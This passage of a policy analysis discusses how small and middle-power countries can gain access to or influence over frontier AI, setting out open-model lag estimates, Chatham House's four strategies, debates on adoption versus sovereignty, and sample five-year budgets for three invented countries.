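Open models are fairly close behind closed ones. On 1 September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. In July 2025, Leicht put the lag at roughly half a year in AI Frontiers, so it may have narrowed slightly. The gap changes with every release, so the September figures could already be out of date.

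A lag in months doesn't directly show how much less an open model can do. That depends on the speed of progress:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would raise that ratio to about 2.8. Faster progress can increase the frontier premium even if the lag stays the same.

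The premium also depends on the work. Mozilla found that both open and closed models could do tasks that take less than eight hours. In professional office work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Open models are also harder to deploy and reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to weaker tools rather than weaker models.

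The present is closest to Transform or Die for models that anyone can buy or download, but it already resembles Chokepoint World for models with strong cyber abilities, such as Mythos. The small premium also depends heavily on China. Seven of the ten models that handled the most text on the routing service OpenRouter in August were Chinese models with open weights. If Chinese developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, the premium could grow within months.

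### Chatham House's four strategies

While Winter-Levy starts from possible futures, Chatham House starts from what a country has:

| Strategy | What the country does | Whom it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain | Countries with an existing industrial strength | Large investment in a position that may not last |
| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | Countries with a serious security threat or few technical staff | Little room for manoeuvre if the partner's priorities change |
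| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with others | Countries that trust each other and face common threats | Needs collective discipline |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries and builds its own capacity where it must | Technically strong countries without an immediate threat, such as Singapore | Expensive to manage, and may make every partner suspicious |

All four routes are open to small countries, but they require different things. Aligning is the easiest to start, but Chatham House's model for it is the UAE, which had money, energy and a useful location to offer. A country without these would get less in return. Hedging requires staff who can make American, European and Chinese systems work together, and few countries of five million people have enough of them. Open models make hedging easier. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models "significantly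 better" than relying on foreign proprietary ones, although some dependence remains. For sharing, it suggests that a few Nordic countries could coordinate investments in green data centres, which would be simpler than getting the whole EU to agree.

Chatham House concludes that countries can secure "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI" this way, but its practical advice mostly serves other aims. None of its twelve recommended steps, three for each strategy, involves asking a developer to test, change or delay a model. Most would secure supplies, money or domestic capacity. The most useful step for shaping development is to harmonise procurement standards and regulation with partner countries, because all of these countries could then demand the same safety terms. A country that follows the advice to keep staff who can evaluate foreign AI would also have people to write those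 terms.

### The case for putting adoption first

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers don't control whether or how AI gets built but, unlike the poorest countries, have working economies and public administrations that it could transform. In their view, since middle powers were never going to win the race to build AI, these countries are free to leave development to others and concentrate on using it well.

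Leicht and Ball don't present this as the easy option. A government would have to guarantee its access to imported models, rebuild public offices around them and find a profitable bottleneck in the AI economy. It would also have to support its citizens as income moves from wages to profits and from their country to those that build AI. They warn against half measures and against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

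The argument holds up well for small countries. A state of one million people has fewer agencies and databases to convert than France, and its ministers can more easily see whether a reform is working. But the more its offices rely on foreign models, the more damaging it would be to lose access to them. Abecassis and colleagues add that suppliers could steal data, hold back their best features or build their own values into the models. A country that avoids these risks by adopting less AI may become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

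In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests limiting the danger with several import deals and some weaker AI capacity at home. By June 2026 he was more pessimistic. He wrote in *The Moonshot* that evidence kept accumulating that frontier models matter and that the United States is unreliable. He still accepts managed dependence as a policy, but he thinks a country must compete at the frontier to call its strategy sovereign, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

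Others think he overrates the frontier. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) attacks his more recent idea of combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra expects this to deepen Europe's dependence and rejects the premise that frontier models are at the core of all value. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that most of the gains will go to hardware suppliers and to the businesses that use models. It recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, meant to keep the market competitive rather than to win.

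Much of this dispute is about the size of the frontier premium. With open models about four months behind, Leicht's critics have the better case on ordinary office work, but Leicht is more persuasive on cyber defence, where an attacker with a model four months newer could do serious damage.

These writers agree more on what to avoid. None of them thinks a small country should build a frontier model alone. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China either. Brookings similarly advises countries to keep enough capacity, bargaining power and freedom to change suppliers that dependence doesn't turn into subordination. This is in tension with Chatham House's advice that an aligned country should commit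 fully to one superpower.

Nearly all of these strategies aim to give a country access to AI or help it cope with the effects. Leverage could also help a country shape AI development, but Winter-Levy recommends it mainly for keeping access. A government that wants to influence how developers build or test models therefore has to add its own specific request.

### From a list of routes to a budget

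A government could make the choice in five steps:

1. Name one decision it wants to change and the people who make it.
2. List what the country can offer those people, and drop anything that others could easily replace.
3. Check whether the offer would still matter if the frontier premium doubled or disappeared.
4. Put most of the money into one or two projects, and keep a reserve until the third year.
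5. Write down in advance what would make it stop, with a date.

The following three countries are invented. Each has $100 million to spend over five years, and a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year, as in the earlier example of a testing institute.

| Millions of dollars over five years | Neutral, wealthy state | EU member with one strong supplier | Digital state of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
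| Main technical project | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Meetings, drafting and staff lent abroad | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Protecting a supply-chain niche | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Adoption and cyber defence | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Training | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Reserve | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The first two countries also need to adopt AI, but their ministries can pay for it from their ordinary budgets.

### A neutral, wealthy state

This country has eight million people, good universities and working relations with both Washington and Beijing. It wants one American and one Chinese developer to each let the same type of independent equipment check what the chips in one of its data centres are doing. The companies' security chiefs and both governments would have to agree. The country can offer each side evidence that the other might accept.

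The main project is a verification laboratory. Thirty engineers cost $37.5 million over five years, which leaves $22.5 million for chips and secure premises. The $15 million for meetings pays for American and Chinese engineers to inspect the equipment together, and the training money pays to prepare inspectors. In Chatham House's terms the country is hedging, so it should expect suspicion from both sides. Publishing the equipment's design would help, because neither government would then have to rely on the laboratory's account of how it works.

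Demand for this work depends more on the speed of progress than on the frontier premium. Faster progress gives each great power more reason to worry about what the other is training. If progress slows, both may lose interest, but the engineers could move to testing how well data centres protect model weights.

The government should stop if neither side has agreed in writing to a trial by the end of the third year, which would save roughly $40 million. If only one side has agreed, the laboratory could continue at half the size with a simpler task, such as confirming that exported chips are at the locations listed on their licences. The government should also stop if the United States and China build an inspection system of their own.

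### An EU member with one strong supplier

The second country has ten million people and a company that makes a laser component for chipmaking machines. Customers would need about four years to replace the component. The government wants one American developer to give government testers two weeks with each new model before release.

As with the coating in the earlier example, a threat to stop exports would reach the developer only indirectly. The niche is more useful when the developer asks Washington for permission to share a model, because the country can then remind Washington that it is a valuable partner. The component could also provide some strategic leverage. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that trade ties are enough while AI remains mainly civilian, but that countries need strategic leverage as its military uses grow.

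Of the $45 million for the niche, $35 million goes into research and training for the next generation of the component, because the current one will become obsolete. The other $10 million pays for a supply-chain audit, screening of foreign takeovers, and trade lawyers. The $30 million for testing covers fifteen specialists and their compute. Another $10 million pays for lending eight people to the EU's AI Office for five years.

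The reserve is too small to protect the country against American retaliation. Exporters in the earlier tariff example lost $500 million a year, so $15 million would cover eleven days of losses. The government should therefore make its request quietly and leave to the EU any demands that might provoke a tariff.

In Chokepoint World, the component would be worth more, but the developer and the US government would also be more reluctant to share models. If the premium disappeared, the testers could do nearly all their work on open models.

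Three events should make the government stop counting on the niche:

- A major customer approves a second supplier.
- The company moves its last production step abroad.
- American export rules begin to cover the component.

If no developer has granted access two years after the first request, the testers should work for the AI Office instead, since it has the legal power to demand access to models.

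### A digitally advanced state of one million people

The third country provides almost all its public services online, but it has no important supplier and little diplomatic weight. Its budget is $20 per head each year, far more than the UK spends per head on its AI Security Institute. Spending all of that on influence would be hard to justify, so $65 million goes to adoption and cyber defence, much as Leicht and Ball recommend. The government shouldn't describe this money as shaping frontier AI, because it buys better services and protection at home.

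The $20 million project is a working copy of the country's digital services, filled with invented citizens. AI agents would try to file claims, change records and get around identity checks, while ten testers watched for fraud or damage. The government wants one frontier developer to add this test to its checks before every release.

It should find out whether anyone wants the test before building it. If each of five developers has an independent 7% chance of being interested, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is. Building the full site immediately costs $20 million either way. If the government first spends $1 million on a simple version and builds the rest only if a developer commits to using it, the expected cost is:

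$1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million

The chance of success is the same, provided the developers answer honestly. If no developer has committed in writing to adopt the test after 18 months, the government should move the remaining money to cyber defence. If one adopts the test, the government should ask it a year later whether a bad result has ever led it to change a model. If not, there is little reason to keep updating the test.

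The project works whatever the frontier premium, because both open and closed models can cause damage in public services. The adoption programme depends more on the premium. If open models fell more than, say, nine months behind closed ones, the country would need to spend its small reserve on securing access to closed models, preferably by negotiating jointly with its neighbours.

### Common errors and their warning signs

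The most tempting mistake is to give every ministry something. If a government divides $100 million equally among ten programmes over five years, each gets $2 million a year, enough for eight specialists and no compute. Chatham House's advice on supply chains, to invest in one or two areas, applies equally here. It is a warning sign if no programme lost money when another gained it, or if a programme could close without any developer noticing.

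Governments also count attendance as influence. This shows when an annual report lists meetings, speeches and signed statements but doesn't compare any developer's practice before and after them. Before each trip, officials could write one sentence about what they expect someone else to do differently as a result. If they can't, it may be enough to join by video call.

A third error is to copy a larger country's institute. A founding plan that covers the same risks as the UK's AI Security Institute with a fraction of the money is a warning sign. A good plan names a skill the country already has. Copying Singapore can also go wrong. The Atlas Institute (2025) recommends Singapore as an example because it makes the most of its constraints instead of denying them. Other countries can easily adopt that attitude, but they would struggle to reproduce Singapore's working relations with both American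 and Chinese companies.

The worst mistake may be to use up political goodwill on a rule that nobody will enforce. Once a developer has ignored one rule without consequences, it has less reason to take the next one seriously, and the government may still have annoyed Washington. A bill that sets fines but provides no investigators is a warning sign. Before the vote, officials can rehearse a case in which a developer refuses to hand over a safety report, and write down what they would do on the first day, after a month and after three months. If all they could do after three months is send another letter, the government should drop the rule and ask the developer to share the report voluntarily.
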